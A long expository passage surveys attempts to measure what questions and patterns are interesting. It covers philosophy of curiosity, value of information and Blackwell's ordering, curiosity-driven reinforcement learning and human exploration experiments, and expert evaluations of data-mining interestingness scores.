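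So the dispute is about the questions at the top of the graph, which do not inherit their significance from anything. Kitcher says some come from practical needs and others from natural curiosity. People want to know how living things grow, what the past was like and what is out in the night sky, and they expect others to understand why. He attributes this curiosity partly to human capacities and partly to culture. Magnus gives the example of a child who looks up at a fossil *Tyrannosaurus* without thinking about what geologists might do with it.

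Magnus also observes that Kitcher leaves natural curiosity largely unanalysed, and that a significance graph doesn't show how much each question matters. Kitcher imagines citizens deciding how to divide up resources by learning about one another's preferences, hearing from experts what research could achieve, and voting. He doesn't expect anyone to hold such meetings, but uses them to define a good distribution of research. This definition is very far from a purpose-free formula because it depends on what the citizens prefer and how they vote.

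### Puzzles and motes of dust

Natural curiosity may have a general form after all. Grimm (2008), in *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, finds Kitcher's account of natural curiosity vague and tries to improve on it. He first rejects the view that every truth has some value, even if more pressing concerns usually outweigh it. If counting the 53 motes of dust on a desk had even slight intellectual value, an immortal with nothing better to do would have a reason to count them. Grimm thinks such an immortality would be dreary, and that knowing the number of motes has no value for other concerns to outweigh.

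Wanting truth for its own sake doesn't imply wanting all of it. Grimm compares this to reading *Don Quixote*. Someone may read the book for its own sake, not to prepare for a class or impress friends, and still have no wish to read the small print in a Sears catalogue. They value the book because it is funny and poignant. Grimm argues that people are similarly interested in particular topics and want the truth about those.

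He then separates intellectual curiosity from curiosity that serves practical concerns. He attributes people's curiosity about what a stranger in a café is reading to the ordinary business of living among other people. Intellectual curiosity begins with puzzlement, as when people ask why the tide is high at one time and low at another.

Judging a question by whether it puzzles someone comes close to a purpose-free standard. The result depends on what that person already believes, but the answer doesn't need to have any use. However, this standard admits too many questions. Grimm quotes Alston's remark that one can ask for an explanation of anything, and sees this as the reason curiosity seems to have no limits. One can then also ask why there are 53 motes on the desk rather than 54, or why one chmess position is a win and the next a draw. Grimm needs some way to say which of these questions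 deserve an answer, and choosing "the ones that puzzle people" again relies on facts about people, which a purpose-free measure was supposed to avoid.

A formula might still happen to agree with human curiosity, but these arguments show that its definition doesn't guarantee it.

### What information is worth

Decision theorists reach a stronger conclusion, because they can calculate what information is worth to a particular person. The engineer Ronald Howard began *Information Value Theory* (1966) by objecting that Shannon's measure ignores consequences. If losing everything on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either carries the same number of bits. Howard concluded that probabilities alone could never describe how much an uncertainty matters to someone making a decision, so he used the value of information instead.

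In his example, a company bids for a contract. The job could cost the company anything from $0 to $1 million, and the lowest rival bid could be anything from $0 to $2 million, with all values in each range equally likely. The company gets the contract if it bids less than its rivals, and its profit is then its bid minus the cost. With no further information, its best bid is $1.25 million, for an expected profit of about $281,000.

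Finding out the cost in advance would add only about $10,000 to the company's expected profit. Finding out the lowest rival bid would add 27 times as much, about $281,000, because the company could bid just below it. But to the nearest $10,000, the rival bid carries only one more bit of information than the cost (about 7.6 bits compared with 6.6).

Knowing both numbers is worth about $302,000, more than the sum of their separate values, because a company that knows both can avoid contracts that would lose money. Since bits from independent sources are additive, converting bits to dollars at a fixed rate would give the wrong answer here, even if each subject had its own rate.

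The value of the same facts can also change when only the available options change. In *Entropy, Information, and Decision*, what a government will pay for a spy's facts depends on the policies open to it, and a person will pay to know whether a used car needs a valve job only if they might actually buy it.

### Two tests and four states

Money is not essential to the argument. Suppose that something is in one of four equally likely states, A, B, C or D. Test 1 shows whether it is in the pair {A, B} or the pair {C, D}. Test 2 shows whether or not it is in D. The result of test 1 is as uncertain as a fair coin toss, so the test provides 1 bit. Test 2 provides

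−(1/4) log₂(1/4) − (3/4) log₂(3/4) ≈ 0.81 bits.

By Lindley's measure, test 1 is the better experiment. Suppose several people use the tests, and each wants only to answer a question correctly.

| What the person must say | No test | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the state is D | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| Which pair it is in | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Exactly which state it is | 25% | 50% | 50% |

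The person who must say whether the state is D can be right 75% of the time without any test, by always saying no. If test 1 points to {A, B}, "no" is certainly right, and if it points to {C, D}, "no" has a 50% chance of being right. The average is still 75%, so test 1 doesn't help this person, whereas test 2 always gives the right answer. For the person who must name the pair, test 1 always gives the right answer. Test 2 identifies the pair when the state is D and otherwise leaves a two-in-three chance that {A, B} is right, for a total of 75%. For the person who must name the exact state, the tests are equally useful, even though test 1 provides more bits.

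No formula can solve this problem, because the person who asks about D needs test 2 ranked first and the person who asks about the pair needs test 1 ranked first. Scoring the tests equally gives neither person any guidance.

Lindley's measure partly recovers if θ is the right question, which here is whether the state is D. Test 1 then provides 0.31 bits and test 2 provides 0.81, so the ranking reverses, as it should. But test 1 still gets 0.31 bits for information that doesn't improve the person's answers. That information could be valuable if the question stayed the same but the consequences of a wrong answer changed. Suppose D is a dangerous fault, with a loss of 10 for missing it and 1 for a false alarm. Without a test, it is best to sound the alarm every time, for an average loss of 0.75. With test 1, the person can stay silent after {A, B}, and the average loss falls to 0.25.

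A designer who doesn't know the users could aim at the average one, but would still have to choose which users to average over. There are seven ways to divide four states into two groups, and so seven yes-or-no questions to ask about them. If all seven are equally likely to come up, a user can answer 71% correctly on average with test 1 and 79% with test 2, even though test 2 provides fewer bits. A different mix of questions, with more weight on whether the state is in {A, B}, would favour test 1.

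### Blackwell's ordering

Some experiments are better than others for everybody. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, used a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman under which one experiment is more informative than another if, in every possible decision problem, it allows any result that the other allows. This can sometimes be shown without checking every decision problem. If someone with the result of the first experiment can imitate the second by adding random noise or discarding information, the first is at least as good for every purpose. Statisticians call this imitation a garbling. Blackwell proved that when there are only two possible states, the result of an experiment that is better for every purpose can always be used to imitate the other. He extended this proof in Blackwell (1953), *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*.

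For example, if a coin is either fair or lands heads 90% of the time, someone with the scale that identifies it correctly 90% of the time can imitate a toss. They report "heads" with probability 0.95 when the scale indicates a biased coin and 0.45 when it indicates a fair one. They then report heads with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.9 if the coin is biased and 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.5 if it is fair, which are the probabilities of a real toss. They could therefore make any decision as well with the scale as with the toss, so nobody has a reason to prefer the toss at the same price.

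Blackwell's ordering doesn't rank the two tests on four states against each other, because neither test's results can be reproduced from the other's. A result of {C, D} doesn't show whether the state is D, and a result of "not D" doesn't show which pair the state is in. But the ordering ranks running both tests above running either one, and a test that identifies the exact state above all of these. This is the equivalent, for experiments, of Magnus's rule that more knowledge is better than strictly less.

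The theorem can be stated a third way, using uncertainty functions. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* defines an uncertainty function as any concave function of the observer's beliefs, which roughly means one that never rises on average when the observer gets evidence. Shannon entropy is one example, and the chance of wrongly judging whether the state is D is another. One experiment ranks at least as high as another in Blackwell's ordering exactly when it reduces uncertainty by at least as much under every such function, so expected information gain never contradicts the ordering. When Blackwell's ordering doesn't rank two experiments, expected information gain still can, but other uncertainty functions may rank them the opposite way.

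Economists have looked for orderings that can compare more pairs of experiments than Blackwell's. Chen (2025) proposes two and uses them to compare experiments for people choosing between only two actions. The four-state example shows a limit to this approach, since two of its users face that kind of choice and still disagree.

### The user behind the bits

If information gain goes beyond what all users can agree on, it does so in line with the interests of one user, Bernardo's experimenter, who only reports beliefs. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of news in some decision problem. Information gain is valid in this sense because it equals the value of news to that experimenter.

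A gambler can play that role. Suppose a bookmaker pays four times the stake on whichever of the four states is true, and each round the gambler splits all their money across the states in proportion to their beliefs. With test 1 they double their money every round. With test 2 they quadruple it a quarter of the time and otherwise multiply it by 4/3, so over many rounds it grows by a factor of about 1.75 per round. Each growth factor is 2 to the power of the number of bits the test provides, so this gambler should rank experiments just as Lindley does.

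A broad group of investors should agree with the gambler. Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano (2010) consider investors who fear ruin and can buy information before choosing among investments that offer no riskless profit. They rank one source of information above another if any investor who would refuse the first at some price would also refuse the second at that price. The expected fall in entropy gives exactly this ranking, whatever the investor's wealth, preferences or available investments. This is the strongest support that decision theory gives to information gain as a general-purpose score. The ranking still depends on the investor's starting beliefs, and Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano show that every ranking of this kind must. The ranking is wrong for someone who has to say whether the state is D rather than choose investments.

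The choice of questions matters even to people who want knowledge and have nothing to decide. Roche and Shogenji, in *Information and Inaccuracy*, interpret expected information gain without referring to decisions, as the expected reduction in the inaccuracy of someone's beliefs. But there are many reasonable ways to score accuracy. Pruss (2025) asks when one experiment is at least as good as another for a given set of questions under every score that is proper in Bernardo's sense. The answer has the same mathematical form as Blackwell's and the same gaps, where neither experiment ranks above the other. Bernardo's other requirement, that the score be local, would single out the logarithmic score and close the gaps, but only once someone has chosen the questions. Of the two tests, Lindley's measure ranks test 1 first if the question is which state it is, and test 2 first if the question is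 whether it is D.

A discovery system with unknown users can therefore safely skip an experiment if the results of another, no more expensive one can be used to simulate its results. For example, it could skip a noisy test when a cleaner version is available, or a summary when it could have the full data. The rule doesn't justify skipping the sand in favor of the stars, because a theory of star formation cannot reproduce the positions of a million grains, and an engineer studying erosion on that beach might well pay for the list.

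## Controlled experiments with learning machines and with people

Experiments can show what happens when a machine or a person follows a measure, which arguments about what the measure should reward can't. Researchers can decide in advance which parts of a small world are noise, which contain patterns and which answers earn a reward, and then observe where a learner spends its time.

### A television in a maze

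The best-known test for noise grew out of successful experiments in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018). The experiments used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The only reward was the agent's own error in predicting what it would see next, a form of surprisal. The agents never received a game's score, yet the better of two versions outscored random play in 75% of 48 Atari games. Another agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. When a single agent controlled both paddles in Pong, its rallies grew so long that the game software broke down.

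Burda and colleagues attribute the link between surprise and score to the games' designers, who lead players from one new situation to the next. A player who keeps finding new things is therefore usually playing well. In Breakout, hitting more bricks leaves a more complicated pattern to predict, while losing every life brings back the familiar full wall. In a few games, such as Ice Hockey, surprise did not go along with the score, and the curious agent could do worse than random play.

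The games also contained little of the randomness that should trap such an agent, so Burda and colleagues tested its effect in a maze of nine rooms, where the agent got one point for reaching the farthest room. Agents with a curiosity reward typically learned to reach that room every time, while agents without one never found it. The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although with enough training some agents still came to reach the room consistently. The point for reaching the room also gave these agents an incentive to leave the screen.

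An earlier remedy was to count only errors about things that the agent's actions can affect. This lets the agent ignore static on a distant screen, but *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that the remedy fails when the agent controls the television, because its own actions then produce the noise.

### Rewarding improvement

Information gain avoids the trap in principle, because the agent learns nothing from static. But it takes a lot of computation, since an agent that sees through a camera would have to maintain a probability for every model of the world it considers possible. A substitute that takes less computation is to train several models and reward the agent for going where their predictions disagree. In front of a noisy screen, all the models eventually predict the same average grey, so the reward fades. Learning progress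 needs only one model, which the agent compares with an earlier version of that model.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, tested a version of learning progress called Learning Progress Monitoring. One network predicts the next observation. A second network learns how large the first one's error used to be, on average, in the same situation. The reward is

reward = expected error before the last update − actual error now

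with both errors on a logarithmic scale. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, they prove that this reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

The simplest test used images of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same 0, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward for both transitions fell to zero after about 150 training steps. A rival method, which estimates the noise and subtracts it, took about 400 steps and gave the random digits more reward until then. Another rival, which rewards observations that differ from earlier ones, gave the random digits more reward throughout.

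A harder test used a simulated car with 100 combinations of position and speed to explore. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers. Hou and colleagues measured how many combinations each method reached, averaged over five runs.

| What the method rewards | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12% |
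| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33% |
| Distance from earlier observations | 82.2% | 53.5% | 35% |
| Error about what the agent can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% | 86% |

Of the seven methods tested, learning progress lost the least to noise, but four of the other six explored more when there was no noise. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is also smaller than the standard deviation among its own runs, which was about 15 percentage points. So the experiment is good evidence that learning progress resists noise, but weaker evidence that it explores best.

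The result also held in larger worlds. In a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit, the method reached 1,434 of them when one wall showed static and 1,340 when a random photograph replaced the agent's view whenever the agent stood idle. It was the best method in both conditions. In three Atari games with the same kind of photographs, its scores changed by less than 5%, while the score of the method that had done best on the ordinary version of Space Invaders fell to zero.

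Learning progress can also fail if the agent estimates it badly. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) put an agent on a 30-by-30 grid where each cell shows 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in one half of the grid keeps the same pattern throughout, while the pixels in the other half are random on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured the agent's prediction error on the learnable half only.

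An agent rewarded for prediction error ended with an average error of 7.11. A model that predicted medium grey for every pixel would have an error of about 7.07, so this agent had learned essentially nothing about the patterns. An agent that moved at random ended at 2.35. An agent rewarded for the simplest form of learning progress, the fall in error after one training step, ended at 2.94, worse than random movement.

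Bhaskara and Wang blame the variability of an estimate based on a single observation, but there is probably another cause. The reward compares the model's error before and after training on the same observation, so the agent can keep collecting small rewards from pure noise as its model starts to memorise each new sample.

Their remedy adds up every later improvement in the agent's prediction of an observation. As with compression progress on fixed data, only the first and last values count:

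total improvement = error at the time of the visit − error after all training

The agent has no access to the final error in advance, so a second network estimates it. This is easier than predicting the pixels, because the network only has to learn how unpredictable a cell is. Its estimate for the random half was within 5% of the true value after 400 steps. The agent then spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half and ended with an error of 1.86, close to the 1.74 of an agent that was given the noise level at the start.

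These agents all kept learning while they explored. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that most agents built on language models don't, because their weights stay fixed while they work. Such an agent might study a new material by generating many hypotheses and testing them in arbitrary order. A curious agent would use its competing hypotheses to predict the result of each possible experiment, run the most informative one and revise the hypotheses. They add that the environment determines what to predict in a maze or a video game, whereas in open-ended research the agent has to choose what to predict.

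### Tasks that are learnable and boring

An agent that ignores noise can still waste time on trivial variations of what it already knows. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools. They kept the 15 tasks that don't concern survival as the interesting ones. They added 90 boring tasks, which repeat an interesting one up to ten times (such as "collect 7 wood"), and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed.

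The experiment compared three ways of choosing which task the agent should practise next. The first chose at random. The second used learning progress, favouring tasks on which the agent's success rate had recently changed. Declines counted as well as gains, so that the agent would return to tasks it was forgetting. The third, OMNI, started from the same learning-progress weights but asked a language model which tasks people would find interesting, given what the agent could already do. It then divided the weights of the tasks the model did not pick by 1,000.

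Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison in two other worlds. In BabyAI, a small set of rooms on a grid, each task is a sequence of up to five instructions, such as going to an object and opening a door. AI2-THOR is a simulated kitchen with unlimited possible tasks. There, the language model proposed new tasks and wrote the code to check whether the agent had completed them. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs.

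| World | Tasks counted | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 15 interesting | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter | 105 interesting or boring | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI | 1,364 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | Those the method had tried | 0 | 2 | 13 |

Learning progress was good at avoiding the impossible tasks in Crafter. But it gave the task of collecting seven pieces of wood more practice whenever the agent's success at it changed, even if the agent was already practising something nearly identical.

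The language model had considerable help in Crafter. Its instructions included worked examples that marked collecting two or three pieces of wood as uninteresting for an agent that can already collect wood. Zhang and colleagues had used the same idea to construct the boring tasks. OMNI did almost as well as an ideal judge they had given the right answers. This shows that the language model could apply their idea of boredom, but not that it could judge independently what matters.

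In the kitchen, the instructions contained no examples, but the comparison was less even. The other two methods drew their tasks from random combinations, such as breaking an egg, then putting a potato in the sink and slicing the bread. Many of these were too hard for the agent. OMNI's tasks included picking up a knife, so some of its advantage probably came from easier tasks rather than more interesting ones.

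The boring Crafter tasks were redundant, and a purpose-free measure can detect redundancy. Once an agent can collect wood, a description of how to collect seven pieces takes only a few more bits, so the extra task should bring little compression progress. The learning-progress measure in the experiment tracked each task separately, so it couldn't detect this overlap. OMNI's agent learned roughly 68 boring tasks, compared with 46 for the learning-progress agent, even though OMNI steered practice away from them. This suggests that an agent that learns the interesting tasks needs little extra practice to learn the boring ones.

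Zhang and colleagues also tried boring tasks that combined two interesting ones or renamed them ("gather wood"), and OMNI again did better than learning progress, but these tasks were also redundant. A harder test would include useless tasks that take real learning and share little with what the agent already knows, such as Dennett's chmess. The Crafter experiments are therefore evidence against learning progress measured task by task, but they don't show how compression progress over an agent's whole history would do.

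A follow-up, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), has the language model write whole environments as code. The model can't consider every earlier task when it invents a new one, so the system then retrieves the most similar archived tasks and judges whether the new one is interesting compared with them. Zhang and colleagues had warned that any such judge would become unreliable once a system optimised against it, and suggested retraining it on new human judgements.

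### People choosing what to learn

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, gave people a similar choice between learnable and unlearnable activities. Their 382 participants played an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn, a player picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked and learned the answer. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined the food. In the next, they differed in two features, only one of which mattered. In the hardest learnable family, the food depended on both features combined. In the unlearnable family, the food was random.

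Everyone tried each family 15 times and then chose freely among the families for 250 turns. The researchers told 196 of the players to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. The other 186 could play as they liked. Those told to learn spent 37% of their turns on the random family, more than on any other, although they should soon have abandoned it if people followed learning progress closely. The players without a goal spent 23% of their turns on the random family and 33% on the easiest one, which they chose most often.

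Ten and colleagues then modelled each player's choices with a score for each family:

score = a × recent success rate + b × learning progress

The recent success rate covers the last 15 guesses, and learning progress is the change in success rate between the earlier and later parts of those 15. The formula combines the two quantities using weights a and b, which differ from player to player. It fitted the choices better than either quantity alone for more than 70% of players in both groups. About 64% of the players whose choices depended mainly on learning progress mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly chose families where they were getting many answers wrong.

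This is good evidence that people notice their own progress, but not that most people seek it. The average weight on learning progress was close to zero in both groups, with a wide spread, so many players must have tended to leave families in which they were improving. The success rate had a clearer effect, since players told to learn tended to choose families with a low success rate. The random family's success rate was always low.

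Chance may also have misled the players. If a player guesses at random, the success rates in the two halves of a 15-guess stretch will differ by about 20 percentage points on average. The random family would therefore often have seemed to offer progress, much as an agent that estimates its own learning poorly can earn reward from noise.

Other experiments support a role for learning progress in human exploration. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let people move between environments with noisy but learnable sequences of events. People were more likely to stay where they were making more progress, and they chose their next environment partly for the progress they expected to make there and partly for its novelty. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*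 (2024), Poli, Meyer and colleagues found the same two influences in 102 children who guessed where characters were hiding.

The researchers could record which families people explored and how much they learned, but the monsters were imaginary, so no family's diet was more worth knowing than another's. The machine experiments have the same limit, since a pattern of pixels on a grid matters only because the experimenters chose to score it. Such tasks can show that learning progress leads a learner to patterns instead of noise, but not that it leads to the patterns most worth finding.

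### Bits or correct answers

In other experiments, people choose what to find out before answering a question. Someone who wants to answer correctly can rank the available evidence by probability gain, the expected increase in the chance of a correct answer. This ranking can differ from the ranking by information gain, as it did for the two tests on four states.

Suppose 70% of the mushrooms in a wood are edible and the rest are poisonous. Half of the edible ones have a ring on the stem, and no poisonous ones do. Dark gills appear on 20% of the edible mushrooms and 70% of the poisonous ones. A person has time to check only one feature before classifying a mushroom.

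| Feature checked | Information gain | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 70% |
| Ring | 0.23 bits | 70% |
| Gills | 0.16 bits | 77% |

The ring provides more bits, but "edible" is the better guess with or without it.

In *Experience matters*, Nelson, McKenzie and colleagues (2010) tested which ranking people use. Earlier results fitted several theories equally well, so they had a computer search for situations where the theories made different predictions. They taught people the probabilities through experience, then let them choose which feature to view. People preferred the feature with the higher probability gain in every situation, even when information gain and the other measures favoured a different one.

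That result clearly counts against information gain as a description of how people choose evidence for a classification. But the participants were trying to classify correctly, so it doesn't show what they would look at out of curiosity.

Probability gain equals the value of information when every mistake is equally bad. With mushrooms, some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose a person gains 1 point for eating an edible mushroom, loses 10 for eating a poisonous one, and scores 0 for leaving a mushroom alone. Checking for the ring is then worth 0.35 points per mushroom, because the person can safely eat those that have one. Checking the gills is worth nothing, because a mushroom with pale gills is still too risky to eat.

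Meder and Nelson (2012), in *Information search with situation-specific reward functions*, tested whether people adjust what they look at to payoffs like these. In one experiment, people first learned to classify examples from feedback about the correct category, and unequal payoffs were introduced only afterwards. People kept choosing the feature that let them classify the most examples correctly, even when another would have earned them more money. When the researchers gave the probabilities in words and numbers instead of letting people learn them through experience, neither accuracy nor payoff consistently predicted what people looked at.

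In another experiment, the unequal payoffs applied from the start of training, and people did learn to choose the feature that earned the most. Meder and Nelson then changed the payoffs for some of them so that only accuracy counted. These people still preferred the feature that would have earned the most under the old payoffs, although it was now the worse choice for both accuracy and money. They still valued information according to the purpose they had learned it for, even though that purpose no longer applied.

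## Expert ratings of patterns found by data mining

Data mining allows a more natural test than laboratory tasks do, because its records come from hospitals, universities and shops, and someone already knows them well. A researcher can mine the records, score each pattern with a formula and ask that person which patterns are interesting.

A mined rule has a condition and a conclusion. Its coverage is the share of records that meet the condition, and its accuracy is the share of those records in which the conclusion holds. In a hospital with 1,000 patients, of whom 500 are women and 50 are pregnant, the rule "if pregnant, then female" has a coverage of 5% and an accuracy of 100%. It also saves one bit on each of the 50 pregnant patients' records for a program that otherwise knows only that half the patients are women. The rule scores well on these measures, but no doctor needs it. Conversely,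 Carvalho and colleagues mention rules with an accuracy of only 40% to 60% that gave doctors new insights.

Data-driven scores need only the records, while user-driven scores are based on a user's beliefs. User-driven scores benefit from some knowledge of the subject, but Ohsaki, Kitaguchi and colleagues (2004), in *Evaluation of Rule Interestingness Measures with a Clinical Dataset on Hepatitis*, point out that these scores require users to state their interests clearly in advance, and so won't find anything completely unexpected. Data miners mostly use data-driven scores to throw out meaningless rules.

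### Nine rules per expert

Most researchers who proposed data-driven scores never showed the rules to a user, but Carvalho and colleagues did. They ran five algorithms on eight data sets and ranked all the resulting rules by 11 data-driven scores. One expert per data set then rated nine rules: the three with the best average rank, three from the middle and the three with the worst. Carvalho and colleagues counted a score as agreeing strongly with the expert if the correlation between its ranking and the ratings was at least 0.6 in the right direction.

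| Data set | Scores that agreed strongly, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Computer science admission exam | 9 |
| Computer science students' registration | 9 |
| Information management admission exam | 8 |
| Intensive care patients | 1 (phi coefficient) |
| Researchers' productivity | 1 (cosine) |
| Census of Londrina | 1 (interest) |
| Census of Curitiba | 1 (InfoChange) |
| Census of Rio Branco do Ivaí | 1 (InfoChange) |

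Of the 88 combinations of score and data set, 31 (35%) showed strong agreement. Nobody could have known beforehand which score to use, since InfoChange was the only score to be the sole success on two data sets.

Even the 35% probably overstates how well the scores perform. Most of them compare how often the condition and the conclusion occur together with how often they would by chance, so they tend to succeed or fail as a group. The 26 strong correlations in the three student data sets are therefore closer to three independent pieces of evidence than to 26.

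The five isolated successes may be luck. A score unrelated to the ratings would reach a correlation of 0.6 on nine rules about 4% of the time. InfoChange is much more likely to reach it by chance, because it applied to only two to five of the nine rules in each data set. In Rio Branco it applied to two, and the correlation between two points is always perfect, either positive or negative, unless there is a tie. Chance would produce roughly three to five strong correlations in these five data sets.

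InfoChange is also the score most like a description length. It compares how many bits are needed to describe a specific rule when the corresponding more general rules are known and when they are not. Its average rank was second best among the 11 scores, but this means little with so few rules.

Attribute surprisingness, the score that did worst overall, is higher for rules whose attributes have lower information gain. Its designers reasoned that users already know which attributes best predict the outcome, so a rule built on weak predictors should surprise them more. In three data sets, the score's correlation with the expert's ratings was between −0.4 and −0.6, meaning those experts tended to find rules with stronger predictors more interesting.

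An expert gave a rule 1 point if it stated a relationship they already knew, 2 if it added a little to their knowledge and 3 if it was new to them. This scale measures novelty to the expert, not importance. A new but useless fact about the census of Curitiba would get 3 points, while a rule that confirmed a treatment the doctors relied on would get 1. These correlations therefore show how well the scores agree with human surprise, or something close to it, and provide almost no evidence about whether the scores identify important rules.

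### One doctor and two rounds of mining

Ohsaki and colleagues used a scale that comes closer to measuring importance. A medical expert rated rules for predicting the course of hepatitis as especially interesting, interesting, not understandable or not interesting. "Especially interesting" meant that a rule was a key to forming or confirming a hypothesis. After the first round of mining, the expert rated three rules especially interesting and nine interesting. Some of these rules suggested that the level of GPT, an enzyme that doctors measure in hepatitis patients, might rise and fall in a three-year cycle, contrary to medical common sense. After a second round, the expert rated two rules especially interesting and six interesting, and a few of these supported this hypothesis.

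Ohsaki and colleagues then compared the expert's labels with 39 data-driven scores. They used each score to assign each label to the same number of rules as the expert had, and ranked the scores by a weighted average of four measures of agreement.

| Score | What it measures | Rank in round 1 | Rank in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of cases with the outcome that meet the condition | 1 | 9 |
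| Chi-squared | Departure from what chance would produce | 3 | 8 |
| Peculiarity | Distance of a rule's values from those of other rules | 9 | 2 |
| Credibility | Strength of the link, weighted by the number of cases | 34 | 1 |
| Normalised mutual information | Bits that condition and outcome share | 38 | 30 |
| Prevalence | How common the outcome is | 39 | 39 |

Normalised mutual information is Lindley's expected information gain divided by the initial uncertainty about the condition. It ranked second to last in the first round and only slightly higher in the second. Five other scores from information theory ranked in the middle both times.

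Credibility rose from 34th place to first between the two rounds, although the expert, the disease and the mining system were the same. There were only 12 interesting rules to find in the first round and 8 in the second, so a few rules can change a score a lot. By the second round the expert also had a hypothesis, and a rule could now interest him because it supported that hypothesis. None of the 39 formulas takes the hypothesis into account.

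Ohsaki and colleagues took a more positive view of the results. Six of the 39 scores, including recall, chi-squared and peculiarity, did well in both rounds, and different scores tended to find different interesting rules. They proposed letting an expert switch between lists sorted by different scores, which leaves the final judgement to the expert. This seems sensible, but the six scores look better here than they would on new data because they were picked after seeing the results.

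### Patterns that compress together

Another drawback of scoring each pattern separately is that the best patterns may all describe the same thing. If shoppers often buy bread, butter and jam together, they also often buy each pair of these items, and a program will report all four combinations. In a data set of 8,124 mushrooms, more than 5.5 billion combinations of features occur at least once.

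*Krimp* (Vreeken, van Leeuwen and Siebes, 2010) looks for a good set of patterns. It describes the data in two parts, a model and the data encoded with that model. The model is a code table, which lists patterns with a short code for each. Krimp considers one candidate pattern at a time and keeps it only if the table and the encoded data together become shorter.

A small example in their paper has eight shopping baskets. Five contain items A, B and C, one contains A and B, one contains only A and one contains only B. Recording the baskets takes about 30 bits if each item has a separate code. If the combinations ABC and AB also have their own codes, the total drops to about 12 bits, plus the bits for the table of codes. ABC describes five of the eight baskets, so its code is only −log₂(5/8), or 0.68 bits, long, while each of the other three baskets takes 3 bits.

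For the mushrooms, Krimp selected 442 of the 5.5 billion combinations in under four hours. These shortened the description to 21% of its length with single items alone. For 88,162 baskets from a Belgian supermarket, Krimp selected 6,264 combinations, which shortened the description by only about 2%.

Vreeken and colleagues tested these selections by using them to classify records. They built a separate code table for each class, such as edible and poisonous mushrooms, and assigned each new record to the class whose table described it in the fewest bits. Their average accuracy over 19 data sets was 84.5%, the same as for support vector machines, a standard method designed for classification. This is good evidence that the chosen patterns reflect real differences between the classes, but it doesn't show that people would want to read them.

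Another experiment by Vreeken and colleagues gives reason to doubt that Krimp selects the most interesting patterns. They removed every combination that Krimp had chosen and ran it again on the rest. In five data sets, the compressed size grew by at most 0.6 percentage points. They took this as a sign that the method is stable, but it also means that a second list, with no combination in common with the first, describes the data almost equally well. Compression can therefore identify how much structure there is without determining which patterns a person should look at.

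### Shuffling the records

*Assessing Data Mining Results via Swap Randomization* (Gionis, Mannila and colleagues, 2006) tests which patterns are more than chance by comparing real data with shuffled copies. The data are tables of 0s and 1s in which, for example, each row is a document, each column is a word, and a 1 means that the document contains the word. Each swap takes two rows and two columns that have 1s at two opposite corners and 0s at the other two, and moves the 1s to the other corners. After many swaps, each document still has as many different words as before and each word still occurs in as many documents, but other connections are gone.

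Keeping the row totals fixed when shuffling a table can change the result of a test. In one example, two tables of 120 rows have identical columns for X and Y, which occur together in 60 rows. A test that considered only those columns would give the same result for both tables. In the first table, the 60 rows are otherwise ordinary. None of 1,000 shuffled copies had as many joint occurrences, and the average was 52. In the second table, the 60 rows also contain almost everything else. The shuffled copies averaged 63 joint occurrences, so 60 is not unusually high.

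They also counted frequent combinations, those that occur more often than a chosen threshold, in six real data sets and in 500 shuffled copies of each.

| Data | Frequent combinations | Average after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Courses taken by students in Helsinki | 9,687 | 442 |
| Words of medium frequency in grant abstracts | 4,854 | 840 |
| Fossil species at European sites | 2,828 | 267 |
| All words in the same abstracts | 1,128 | 1,005 |
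| Baskets from a Belgian supermarket | 1,384 | 1,616 |
| Clicks on a Hungarian news site | 1,436 | 5,645 |

The students' courses clearly contain structure beyond the popularity of each course and the number each student took. In the supermarket data, shuffling left about as many frequent combinations as before, and 88% of the original ones were still frequent. Krimp, a quite different method, could hardly compress the same baskets, so both results indicate that they contain little structure of this kind. Shuffling the news clicks increased the number of frequent combinations, perhaps because the site's links keep readers of some pages away from others.

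Vreeken and colleagues used the same shuffle to check Krimp. One of their data sets, on applications to nursery schools, compressed to 45.5% of its original length. Its 1,000 shuffled copies compressed only to about 77.5%.

Shuffling is therefore a good test for noise, but many of the patterns that pass it are already familiar. In the grant abstracts, "address" and "result" occurred together 691 times both before and after shuffling, so this pattern fails the test. The words "partial", "differential", "equations" and "solutions" occurred together 679 times, compared with an average of less than 0.4 after shuffling. That connection is obviously real, but mathematicians already know it.

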